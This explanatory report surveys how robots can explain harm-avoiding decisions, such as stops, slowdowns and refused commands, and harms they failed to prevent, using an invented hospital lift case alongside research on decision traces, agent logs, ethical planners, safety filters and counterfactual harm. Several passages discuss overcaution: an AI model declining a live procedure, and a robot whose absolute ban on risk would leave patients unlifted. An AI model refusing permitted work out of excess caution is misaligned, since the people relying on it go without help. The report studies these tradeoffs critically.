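# How robots can explain decisions that avoid harm or fail to avoid it

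## What is there to explain when a robot avoids harm or fails to?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and then moves. Robots now share rooms with people in hospitals, care homes and workplaces, where a moving arm or a loaded cart can injure someone. Engineers therefore build them to stop, slow down, refuse a command or change their plan when they predict or detect a danger to a person. These harm-avoiding decisions can succeed, come too late, or spare one person while hurting another. In any of these cases, someone may want to know why the robot acted as it did.

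Explainable robotics studies how robots can explain their decisions. Setchi, Dehkordi and Khan (2020), in *Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a separate research area after finding the subject almost absent from discussions of future technology. They observe that patients do not normally question a physician's authority but would expect a robot that helps them with rehabilitation exercises to give reasons.

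This report uses "decision" loosely to mean that a robot's software selected one action when it could have selected another. The word does not imply that the robot has a mind. The rule that selects the action is the robot's policy, whether a programmer wrote it or a learning algorithm produced it.

### How a robot arrives at a movement

Setchi and colleagues borrow a definition of autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan, and act to reach a goal without external control. This definition covers most of the stages. In sensing, the robot uses cameras, laser scanners and force sensors to estimate where things and people are. In planning, its policy proposes an action. A safety controller then checks the proposal against safety constraints, which are conditions the action must meet, such as a minimum distance from people, and can override the plan. Finally, the motors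 and brakes produce the movement, and the cycle starts again, usually many times a second.

The check can be as simple as comparing a measurement with a limit, or it can involve prediction. Robohub's *ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* describes a design in which the robot generates possible next actions, tests each one in an internal model and blocks those with unsafe consequences. The robot's ordinary selection mechanism then picks among the rest.

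A 2026 operation on a mouse shows how the simple kind of check works. According to NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*, a team at Exin Therapeutics connected an AI agent to a motorised rig for injecting a gene therapy into the mouse's brain. After a disconnection, the system calculated a target at 34 mm along one axis, although the rig's range ended at 30 mm. The safety checks blocked the movement, and the agent declined to retry. Manual movements during an earlier pause had made the controller's estimate of the rig's position wrong, and the checks caught the error two stages later.

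Harm can start at any stage, through something the robot does or fails to do. A scanner can miss a person behind a curtain, so the arm hits them, or mistake the curtain for a person and delay a cart carrying blood for an emergency. A planner can choose a route over somebody's feet, or never generate the one option that would have helped, such as calling a nurse. A safety controller can allow a dangerous movement if its limit is too lax, or block a movement that a patient needed if the limit is too strict. Brakes can jolt a load, and weak motors can let it sag. Even when the resulting injury looks the same, the correct explanation and the repair depend on where the failure occurred.

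Failing to act can be as serious as doing something wrong. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, give the example of a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from an incision. In their view, the robot causes the resulting infection rather than merely allowing it, because it had taken on the task. The same reasoning applies to any robot that stops partway through a job that someone's safety depends on.

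### A lift that stops halfway

In this invented case, a hospital robot is lifting a patient in a sling from a bed to a chair. One of its safety constraints is to stay at least 0.5 m from other people. When a nurse comes within 0.4 m, the safety controller overrides the planned movement and the robot stops. The patient slips in the sling and bruises an arm.

The same decision avoided one harm and failed to avoid another. Anyone can see the bruise, but the only evidence that the arm would have hit the nurse is a distance reading and a guess about where the two were heading. A robot that stops early and often will seem to have prevented many injuries, most of which would not have happened even if it had kept moving.

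The patient would ask why the robot stopped while they were hanging there, and whether it will do so again. The operator, the staff member who runs the lift, would ask why it did not lower the patient first, or sound a warning while the nurse was still a metre away. The technician who services the machine would ask which sensor gave the 0.4 m reading, how hard the brakes came on, and whether a gentler stop would have kept the patient in place. Drawing on a Royal Society study, Setchi and colleagues similarly say that developers may need technical detail about how a system processes data, while end users need an accessible account of which factors mattered and how. Experiments would have to test whether the answers help any of these people.

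Their questions are of three kinds:

- A **why** question asks what produced the action that the robot took.
- A **why not** question asks what ruled out another action, usually one that the asker expected or would have preferred.
- A **what if** question asks for a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different: the nurse at 0.6 m, say, or a limit of 0.3 m.

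Why, why-not and what-if questions require different things of the robot. A good decision trace, the stored record of what the robot sensed, which constraints were active and what it then did, is enough to answer many why questions. A why-not question also requires a record of the options that the planner considered. If the planner never generated "lower the patient, then stop", the explanation should be that the robot never considered this option, rather than that it rejected it. To answer a what-if question, someone has to rerun the decision with changed inputs, on the robot or on a model of it, and an answer from a model is only as accurate as the model.

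### Explanations and justifications

"Why?" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Sakai and Nagai (2021) take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*. They imagine a person who sends a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The answer to "how come?" is that a younger brother drank the cold one that morning. The answer to "what for?" is that the user will then have a cold drink to take out later. They consider "what for?" the more important question.

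For the lifting robot, the "how come?" answer is that a distance reading fell below 0.5 m, and the "what for?" answer is that the robot stopped to keep its arm from hitting the nurse. But the robot's software may not represent that purpose. If the controller only compares two numbers, the purpose was that of the engineers who set the limit. If a robot simulates collisions before it moves, a predicted injury is one of the causes of the stop.

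An explanation is an account of why the robot acted as it did. A justification is an explanation that also identifies which norm or value the action served, for instance that a robot must not endanger bystanders in order to finish its task. The patient can accept the explanation but reject the justification, agreeing that the nurse was too close but not that this was a good enough reason to leave somebody hanging in a sling. A justification can also cite an admirable principle but give a false account of the cause, so both the principle and the account need checking.

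The timing of an explanation also matters. One given at the time draws on what the robot's software has available at that moment, while one reconstructed later draws on whatever the robot stored and what people have since found out. In the mouse operation, the agent reported after the blocked movement that nothing had moved and said, "I'm not retrying." The team reset the reference point and asked again. The agent ruled out an outdated reference point as the cause and again declined. Neither message, as NDTV quotes them, identifies the manual movements that had caused the trouble.

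Likewise, a lifting robot's message at the moment it stops could mention the nurse but not the bruise, which hasn't happened yet. A later account can cover both, but people who know about the bruise may wrongly infer from the record that the software chose between nurse and patient. Any reconstruction is also limited by what the robot stored, which is why some engineers want robots to carry something like a flight recorder.

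The timing of an explanation is separate from the method used to produce it. Setchi and colleagues distinguish post-hoc systems, which explain a particular decision made by a model that people cannot read, from ante-hoc systems, such as decision trees, which people can interpret by design. Either kind can explain a decision within a second or a month later.

### Who decides what at the end of 2026

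In surgery the surgeon still makes nearly all the decisions. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified the 49 surgical robots that they found among clearances by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2015 to 2023. Their scale runs from 1 to 5:

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) |
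| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 (6%) |
| 4 and 5 | Has high or full autonomy | 0 |

Even at levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the automated actions and decides which ones the robot should carry out. TSolution One, a level 3 machine, prepares bone for a knee or hip operation by itself while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

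Those figures end in 2023, but later sources give much the same picture. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system has reached full autonomy and that AI in surgical robots still mainly assists clinicians. The most striking laboratory result comes from SRT-H, a Johns Hopkins University system that learned from videos of surgeons and completed a 17-task gallbladder procedure on all eight organs in the test. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that the organs were outside any living body, so the test involved no bleeding or other complications of a real operation.

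News reports can mislead on this point. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) reports that human surgeons remotely controlled the two humanoid robots that operated on pigs in July 2026, though its headline could be read to mean that the robots acted alone. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), the surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, is still responsible for the patient's safety.

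Outside the operating theatre, robots have more freedom but mostly do more routine jobs. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes machines that carry specimens, medicines and equipment, and one that moves empty hospital beds. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) reported that the care robots on show in Seoul in September 2026 were specialised devices for tasks such as bathing, feeding and transfer, and that none were humanoids.

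The closest real counterpart to the invented lifting robot is AIREC, a humanoid on wheels. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes how AIREC learned in simulation to move a human model from a bed to a wheelchair through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error against a numerical score. The physical robot has since done this in a laboratory with a 15 kg mannequin. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports two further limits in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026): the robot's shoulders are too weak for people above about 50 kg, and it ran its learned movements open-loop, that is, without correcting them as it went. Movements replayed this way don't include a response to a nurse who walks up. The invented robot is therefore stronger and better at reacting to people than real robots of its kind, although stopping at a minimum distance is an ordinary function in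 other kinds of robot.

### Why "do no harm" is hard to program

The medical principle of nonmaleficence, or "do no harm", seems well suited to healthcare robots. Hutler and colleagues argue that these robots must follow it because the people who use them must. A nurse may not escape a duty to a patient by handing the task to a machine that does not observe that duty. They allow exceptions where the stakes are trivial, as when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps a toe. But engineers run into difficulty when they try to write the rule down.

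The software first needs a definition of harm. Hutler and colleagues call for a "harm ontology", a systematic catalogue linking features of objects to particular people's vulnerabilities. A cleaning robot that nudges a healthy adult does little harm, but the same nudge against an old person's walking stick can cause a serious fall. The catalogue would also have to cover distress and loss of dignity, which distance sensors don't measure. Whether an action counts as harm can also depend on context. A surgical incision would be an injury anywhere else, but in the operating theatre it is part of the treatment and is a harm only if it is flawed.

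Another question is which harms a robot has a duty to prevent or respond to. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs can hardly have a duty to prevent a fall on the upper floor, but it might have a duty to call an ambulance if it hears the fall. The traditional principle treats causing harm as worse than allowing it. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics blurs this distinction by forbidding a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Robohub presents the simulate-and-block design as a way to implement something like Asimov's First and Third Laws, but concedes that the result would probably not satisfy a moral philosopher.

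What the rule requires of the lifting robot depends on where the line between causing and allowing harm is drawn. If stopping counts as merely allowing the patient to slip, the robot must stop every time, however precariously the patient is hanging. But if, as the sponge example suggests, a robot that has picked somebody up causes whatever follows from abandoning the lift, the rule forbids both carrying on, which may injure the nurse, and stopping, which may injure the patient. The rule offers no way to weigh one harm against the other, because nonmaleficence does not permit harming one person to protect others.

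A robot can avoid the dilemma by refusing to begin, but then the task goes undone. In the mouse experiment, one of the AI models, Anthropic's Opus 5, completed a dry run with water and graph paper but declined the live procedure on the grounds that an interruption midway could leave the animal with a needle in its brain. A lifting robot that applied the same caution would leave its patients in bed. Every lift carries some risk, so a robot with an absolute ban on risking harm could not lift anyone.

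In practice, engineers replace the principle with a proxy. Hutler and colleagues compare robots with search-and-rescue dogs, which a trainer could perhaps teach to go to children first but not to judge whose life to save. The 0.5 m limit is one such proxy. It is easy to check and report, but it applies equally whether the robot's arms are empty or holding a patient in the air. People had to choose both the distance and the response, a dead stop. Hutler and colleagues see which trade-offs a robot may make as a political question that society should settle through its laws and democratic institutions.

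## How can a robot explain what it did to prevent harm?

Most robots that stop for a person signal it with a light, a warning sound or a few words on a screen. People nearby learn that the robot has reached a limit, but not which one or how to get it moving again. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes answering these people's questions from the same data that the safety controller used when it intervened.

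### Answering from the decision trace

At every time step, the robot holds a safety state, S = (H, R, E, P). H describes the human's position, direction of movement and role. R describes the robot's own pose, speed and load. E describes the surroundings, such as obstructions and moving equipment. P contains the safety parameters, such as the minimum distance from people or the lowest acceptable visibility.

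The safety controller tests each proposed action against the limits in P. When it overrides an action, it substitutes a safer one, using a fixed order of priority if several constraints are active at once. The robot then stores the decision trace D = (S, u, C), where u is the action and C is the set of active constraints.

When somebody asks a question, the program classifies it and runs one of three operations:

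- For **why**, it looks up the constraint in C that triggered the action.
- For **why not**, it tests the alternative that the person named against P and reports the limit that this alternative would break.
- For **what if**, it copies S, changes the detail in question and recomputes the constraints with P unchanged. If no constraint now blocks the other action, it reports that the action is possible.

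P stays fixed for safety. A worker can ask what would happen if she stood somewhere else, but she cannot persuade the robot to accept a looser limit.

In the worked example, a mobile robot arm is carrying a steel beam on a building site. A forklift blocks its view, and its visibility confidence falls to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6, so the robot slows down. When asked why, it says that its sensing confidence fell below the safe threshold. In a longer version, the robot pauses and a worker asks what would happen if he guided it past the forklift. The program recomputes the constraints, and the robot offers to follow him if he stays within one metre of its right side.

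Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues use 1.5 m as an example of a minimum distance, and a worker one metre away would be too close. The robot could therefore make this offer only if its guidance mode had its own distance limit or took priority over the ordinary one. The answer to the worker's question depends on the priority order, which the paper mentions but doesn't spell out.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated the rule-based system on a simulated sequence of events. They did no user study and did not model sensor uncertainty. They showed that a program can produce such answers from a trace, but not that a builder standing next to a steel beam would understand the answers or find them useful.

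### Three questions for the lifting robot

For the hospital lift, H would record that a nurse is 0.4 m away, and R would record that a patient is hanging in the sling. P would contain the minimum distance of 0.5 m. The action u would be "stop", and C would contain only the condition that the distance is below 0.5 m.

**Why did you stop?** The program looks up C, and the robot answers, "My sensor measured a person at 0.4 m, and my minimum is 0.5 m." If the scanner had mistaken a curtain for the nurse, "a person was 0.4 m away" would be false, but the answer that mentions the sensor would still be true and would give the technician something to check.

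If someone asks the robot, "Why didn't you lower the patient first?", the answer depends on how the engineers wrote the constraint. If it forbids all movement when somebody is within 0.5 m, lowering the patient would break it, and the program can report that. If it forbids only movement towards the person, lowering the sling straight down may break no limit, and the program then has none to report. In the prototype, each condition leads directly to one behaviour, so the correct answer would be that the rule for closeness prescribes only a stop, which a program that only looks for broken limits will not find.

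Even when the search finds a broken limit, it does so after the event, so the program should not present that limit as the robot's reason for not choosing the option.

If the technician asks what would have happened had the nurse been at 0.6 m, the program changes the distance, finds no active constraint and reports that the lift would have continued. It cannot tell whether the patient would have stayed in place, because it recomputes only the constraints, not how a body moves in a sling. It also cannot answer questions about a different limit, such as 0.3 m, because P is fixed. To test that limit, she would have to rerun the trace on a separate copy of the controller, away from patients.

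The patient is missing from C because no constraint protects her. Suppose the engineers add one against stopping abruptly with somebody in the sling. Both constraints could then be active at once, and the priority order would determine whether the nurse or the patient came first. An explanation would therefore need to include the order as well as the two constraints.

People's questions are also less precise than the three categories suggest. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites several studies in which people's questions about plans took the form "why this instead of that?" But in the user questions collected in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), only 28% of the why-questions named the alternative. A patient who asks "Why did you stop?" may mean "instead of putting me down", and the robot would not answer that by citing a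 distance reading. She may also want to know whether the robot always stops when somebody walks past, which depends on its general rules and can't be determined from the trace of one lift.

### Agents programmed with beliefs and goals

Several researchers and organisations have called for robots to have a button that people can press to ask "Why did you do that?" Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype for robots whose high-level decisions come from a cognitive agent, a program that keeps explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is just a stored item of data, such as "obstacle ahead", and a goal is a condition the program works to bring about. They used the programming language Gwendolen, in which each plan has a triggering event, a condition that the agent's beliefs and goals must satisfy, and a series of steps.

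While the agent runs, it logs events such as new perceptions, changes to its goals, the selection of a plan and the execution of an action. Saving the agent's complete state at every step would slow it down, so the log keeps the changes, from which a program can reconstruct the rest. To answer a why-question, the program works backwards:

1. The robot performed the action because it had selected a plan containing that action.
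2. It selected the plan because the triggering event had occurred and the plan's condition held.
3. It held the relevant belief because it had perceived something, or because the programmer had put the belief there at the start.

The program stops after a step or two unless the user clicks for more. A dictionary written for each application translates the code into ordinary language. Since an agent often alternates between several tasks, each task has a number, which keeps the program from using an event in one task to explain a step in another.

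Koeman and colleagues tried the method on small tutorial programs, including one for a robot that lifts rubble, and on an agent that guides an uncrewed aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The developers of the aircraft agent said the explanations would be useful to its expert users. Koeman and colleagues did not formally evaluate the prototype, and they left why-not questions for later work.

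If the lifting robot ran on such an agent, it could answer that it stopped because it believed somebody was too close, and that its plan for this situation is to stop. If the patient clicked once more, she would see the distance reading. The explanation would end there, without giving a purpose, unless the programmers had made "keep bystanders unhurt" a goal and stopping a means to it.

A similar approach suits robots that avoid obstacles. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a rover that heads for waypoint C instead of B after its agent interprets sensor data as an obstacle. The rover could use its log to tell the operator that it detected an obstacle on the way to B and must not collide with obstacles. It could also show a picture of the supposed obstacle so the operator can check whether anything is there.

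*Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that ordinary path planners typically return a route or a failure message without giving a reason for either. It proposes adding knowledge about what nearby objects are and what can be done with them. A library robot could then report, for example, that a chair is in the way and that somebody could move it, which is more useful than "path blocked".

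An older solution was to build the navigation software from parts that each had an understandable purpose. *WHY* (2017) explains the moves of a robot whose software consists of named "Advisors". One rules out moves that would bring the robot within a set distance of an obstacle, while others favour open space or a short route to the target. The program turns the comments of the Advisors responsible for a move into a sentence.

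### Citing an ethical principle

None of these methods can tell the patient whether protecting the nurse was a good enough reason to stop. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, deal with this kind of question for robots that plan a whole sequence of actions in advance. Engineers give each action and each possible fact about the world a number, which is negative if the thing is bad. A program then checks the plan against one of three principles:

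- **Deontology** permits a plan if it contains no action that is bad in itself.
- **Utilitarianism** permits a plan if no other reachable outcome has a higher total value.
- **Do no harm** permits a plan if it causes no bad fact that holds at the end.

Each principle is a logical formula, so the program can compute which facts make it true or false. For example, a plan might have three actions, the last two of which are bad in themselves. Deontology forbids a plan that contains even one such action, so the program can cite either one as a reason. It can also work out that the robot would have to avoid both to make the plan permissible.

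A user can also ask why the robot chose A rather than B, and name a principle. The program changes the planning problem to require that the plan include B and satisfy the principle, then runs the planner again. If no such plan exists, it drops the principle and requires only that the plan include B, to show what is wrong with B. It then shows the verdict and the reason for each plan side by side. The user can then try another alternative or principle.

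Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one other person. The program's "do no harm" principle forbids pulling the lever because that would cause the one death. Its utilitarian principle permits pulling it because saving five lives is better than saving one.

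They also tested the explanations online, with 245 participants in the analysis. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the trolley problem with a reason from one of the three principles. They then predicted its verdict on a different case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge. Participants who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than those who had read either of the other reasons. The utilitarian and deontological groups had both read that pulling the lever was permissible, so participants must have used the reason as well as the verdict to make their predictions. Describing the alternative as well made no statistically significant difference. The study covered one family of dilemmas and three simple principles, so it does not show that people could follow a robot's reasoning about a busy ward.

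To apply the method to the lift, suppose the planner predicts that carrying on will injure the nurse, which an engineer has valued at −10, and that stopping will bruise the patient, valued at −2. Deontology permits both actions, since neither is bad in itself. Utilitarianism permits only stopping. "Do no harm" forbids carrying on, and it also forbids stopping if the engineer listed "the patient slips" as an effect of stopping. In the trolley model of Krarup and colleagues, doing nothing has no bad effects because the five deaths are already part of the starting situation. If the engineer modelled the lift in this way, the principle would permit stopping, because in the model stopping would not cause the bruise. The patient would take this verdict as a moral finding, although it follows from how the engineer wrote the model.

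These explanations can also mislead because the user picks the principle. The program can show that a plan is permissible under utilitarianism even if the robot planned it under "do no harm". It then gives a justification that the robot could have had. The principle is also part of the reason the robot acted only if the principle restricted the planner at the time.

### Refusing a harmful command

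A robot that refuses an order does so before acting, so the person who hears its explanation can still change something. *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (Robohub, 2016), by the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, gives the example of a kitchen robot ordered to lift a knife and walk forward while a chef stands in front of it. The robot in Scheutz's laboratory has a general rule that lets it refuse instructions that could cause harm.

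*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes five things a robot should check before accepting a command: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the action would violate a norm. If the robot refuses, it can explain why by naming the check that failed.

In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands at the edge of a surface and an operator tells it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no support ahead, so it refuses, gives that reason, and stores the finding as a belief. When the operator repeats the command, a safety rule blocks it before the robot tries anything, and the robot says that walking forward is unsafe. The operator then promises to catch it, which the program treats as an exception to the rule, and the robot walks on the next command.

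The refusal was useful because it explained the problem to the operator, who could then offer a solution. But the program accepted his promise without evidence. If the lifting robot refuses to start because a nurse is too close, and the operator replies that she has gone, the robot should check with its scanner before starting.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that it makes no sense to build machines that refuse unless they can give reasons. The reasons should depend on the type of refusal. If the task is impossible, the robot should report what it tried and what happened. A refusal on safety grounds needs a safety analysis. If the robot refuses on ethical or legal grounds, it should cite the norm and its purpose. If it has something more urgent to do, it should explain its priorities, as when a nursing robot leaves a request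 for water because another patient is showing signs of cardiac arrest.

The reason also determines whether a person may override the refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues would let people accept a danger to themselves but not impose one on bystanders, who cannot consent to it. Their first example does not quite fit this rule. A robot guide dog refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light, and they say the owner should have no choice, although the danger is to the owner. With the lifting robot, the operator gives the command but the patient is in the sling. Their argument implies that the patient counts as a bystander, so the operator could not accept a risk on her behalf. It is unclear whether the patient could accept it herself.

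Researchers have studied how people react to robots' refusals more than most of this subject, though mainly through stories and videos. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, to rate robots in stories that had received risky orders, such as lifting a crate stacked above the robot's rated capacity. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 for robots that obeyed, 6.11 for those that refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 for those that refused and proposed a safer way, such as fetching a dolly. Every refusal in the stories came with a reason, so it is unclear how much of the added trust came from the explanation and how much from the refusal itself.

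*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites chatbot studies in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. Users also viewed refusals without an explanation more negatively than refusals that came with safe general information. No one has tested whether this holds for a robot that is holding a person.

Tone matters as well. For *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) showed 58 people videos of a robot refusing improper requests. Viewers thought the robot too harsh, and liked it less, when it rebuked somebody for wanting a hint in a board game. There was weaker evidence that they thought it too gentle when it responded with only a mild question to a request to look inside another person's wallet. An operator who hasn't noticed the nurse doesn't deserve a rebuke, so the lifting robot could say, "I can't start yet,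 because someone is 0.4 m away and I need 0.5 m. If she steps back, I can lift."

A robot's refusal can be persuasive without being correct. Briggs and colleagues also describe experiments in which a robot protested when people told it to knock down a tower of drink cans that it had just built. Between about a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. A hidden person controlled the robot, and nobody was in danger.

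### What a learned policy takes away

The four main methods need different things from the robot:

| Method | What the software must contain | What it can answer | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trace (Xu and colleagues) | Written safety constraints and a record of the state, action and active constraints | Why, why not, and what if under fixed limits | Simulated example |
| Log of an agent's events (Koeman and colleagues) | Readable beliefs, goals and plans | Why | Tutorial programs and developers' comments |
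| Ethical planner (Krarup and colleagues) | A model of actions and outcomes, with a moral value for each | Why this plan rather than that one, under a chosen principle | Online study with 245 people |
| Refusal rules (Briggs and Scheutz) | Rules about roles and dangers, and sensors that detect those dangers | Why the robot will not obey | Demonstrations on a robot |

All of them require someone to write down the possible reasons beforehand. A learned policy replaces much of that writing with numbers adjusted during training. Briggs and colleagues argue that systems which learn how to behave from people, without explicit norms, cannot justify their decisions because they contain no principle to refer to. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, add that a system without access to its own workings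 can only rationalise its behaviour afterwards, with no guarantee that the rationalisation describes what drove the behaviour.

The problem is worst for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. They do not always stop when they should, and *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) found that they can also stop in unsafe ways, for example by dropping a bottle they were holding. One remedy is to train them on examples of refusal. *HazardArena* (2026) tries this, and tests models on pairs of scenes that require the same movements but differ in whether the action is dangerous. Such training may make a robot refuse to hand a knife to a baby, but it does not by itself give the robot a rule it could cite to explain the refusal.

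The alternative is to put a readable guard around the model. *RoboSafe* (2025) checks a learned agent's actions against executable safety rules. For example, the agent may switch on a microwave with food inside, but not one with a metal fork inside. RoboSafe reduced hazardous actions by 36.8% compared with other leading methods, with little loss of task performance. Such a guard restores part of what the decision trace offers, because it can report which rule blocked an action, but it doesn't explain why the model proposed that action.

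Much robot motion passes through a safety filter, a more mathematical kind of guard. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor that checks whether a proposed command is safe, a fallback policy, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters switch to the fallback only at the edge of the safe region. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that others change each command as little as necessary. These filters use a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. In the simplest version, h may not fall faster than γh, where γ is a constant.

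For the lift, let h be the distance to the nurse minus 0.5 m, and let γ be 2 per second. With the nurse standing still 0.7 m away, h is 0.2 m, so the arm may approach her at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the planner commands 0.6 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.4 m/s. The robot can then explain that it slowed down because it was 0.7 m from a person, where its limit is 0.4 m/s. It can also explain that at 0.9 m the limit would have been 0.8 m/s, so the filter would have left the planned speed unchanged. To do so, it has to store both the planner's command and the command sent to the motors, but the trace of Xu and colleagues has a place for only one action.

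This works because h has a plain meaning. If engineers instead train a neural network to compute h from sensor data, the filter can work the same way, but the trace shows only that a number came close to zero. A technician can change the inputs and see how the number changes, but she can't tell from the trace whether it fell because of the nurse, the bed rail or a shadow.

If the policy itself has learned to stop for people, even the number may be missing. The arm halts before the nurse comes within 0.5 m, so no constraint becomes active and C is empty. The robot may have protected her earlier and more smoothly than the safety controller would have, but a program that searches C for the reason will find nothing.

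## How can a robot explain harm it did not prevent?

When a robot stops in time, its decision trace usually contains the reason, because a safety constraint became active. When somebody gets hurt anyway, the trace may not contain the reason, which may be something the robot never sensed. For example, if a strap on the patient's sling works loose and the lifting robot has no sensor on its straps, the trace will show that the robot stopped with a nurse 0.4 m away, but nothing about the strap. The cause may also be something the robot did not do, such as lowering the patient first, and a log of actions does not record omissions.

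The robot may not even have a record of the injury. It records that it stopped, but not that the patient slipped, unless it monitors how she is lying in the sling. Before it can explain her bruise, someone has to tell it about the bruise and work out how the stop was related to it.

### Worse off than what?

Under the most widely accepted definition of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a way to calculate harm based on this definition. "Without it" is too vague for a calculation, so whoever asks the question must state a default action to compare with. This might be giving a placebo when assessing a medicine, or giving the standard treatment when assessing a doctor accused of negligence.

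In their formula, a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome, ā the default action, and U the value of an outcome to the person affected:

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Outcomes that would have been worse for the person count as zero in this sum and go into a separate total for benefit, so benefits can't offset harms.

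Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show why counting outcomes isn't enough to measure harm. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But half of the people killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. Similarly, two lifting robots could have the same injury rate even though only one injures people who would otherwise have been fine.

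For the lift, suppose the patient values reaching the chair unhurt at 1.0, staying in bed unhurt at 0.9, a bruised arm at 0.7 and a fall at 0.2. Both the case and these numbers are invented.

| Alternative to the dead stop | What happens to the patient | Value to her | Harm done to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lifting, and the nurse steps clear | She reaches the chair unhurt | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Keep lifting, and the arm hits the nurse | The sling swings and she falls | 0.2 | 0 |
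| Lower her slowly | She is back on the bed unhurt | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Never start | She stays in bed unhurt | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Nobody knows whether the nurse would have stepped clear. If the chance was 80%, the harm of stopping compared with "keep lifting" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because stopping may have spared the patient a fall.

Comparing the lift with lowering her slowly gives the same number as comparing it with never starting, but the two comparisons concern different decisions. The first shows a fault in how the robot responded to the nurse, while the second concerns the operator's decision to lift her at all. The result also depends on the patient's preferences. Someone who would rather have a bruise than another day in bed might value staying in bed at 0.6, and compared with that, the lift did her no harm.

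A manufacturer could propose yet another default. If the hospital's procedure prescribes a dead stop, then the robot took the default action, and the calculated harm is zero whatever happened to the patient. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) make this objection in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, using the example of a doctor who prescribes the usual medicine to a patient with a rare allergy. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, although he did what doctors do by default. Richens and colleagues reply that the result only means that an action is no more harmful than itself, and that the medicine should be compared with no treatment. The reply is fair, but it leaves the choice of default to whoever does the calculation. A robot that reports "no harm" therefore tells the patient very little unless it also names the comparison it used.

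### Which alternatives count

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if the person ends up below the default level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. The harm is "strict" if the alternative would not have left the person worse off.

One of their examples closely resembles the lift. An automated car detects a stationary car that it is on course to hit within 8 seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence instead of alerting the driver, Bob. The crash injures Bob, though much less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer says the car had two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing. If those were the only options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly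 harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and that he could then have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but they use their definition to show that the two sides disagree about which options the car had.

An engineer who lists only "stop" and "carry on" as the lifting robot's options is in the same position as the manufacturer, at least if carrying on would have ended in a fall. When the patient asks why the robot didn't lower her, she is in the same position as Bob. An explanation of the bruise should therefore include the options the planner considered and whether the robot could physically have done anything else.

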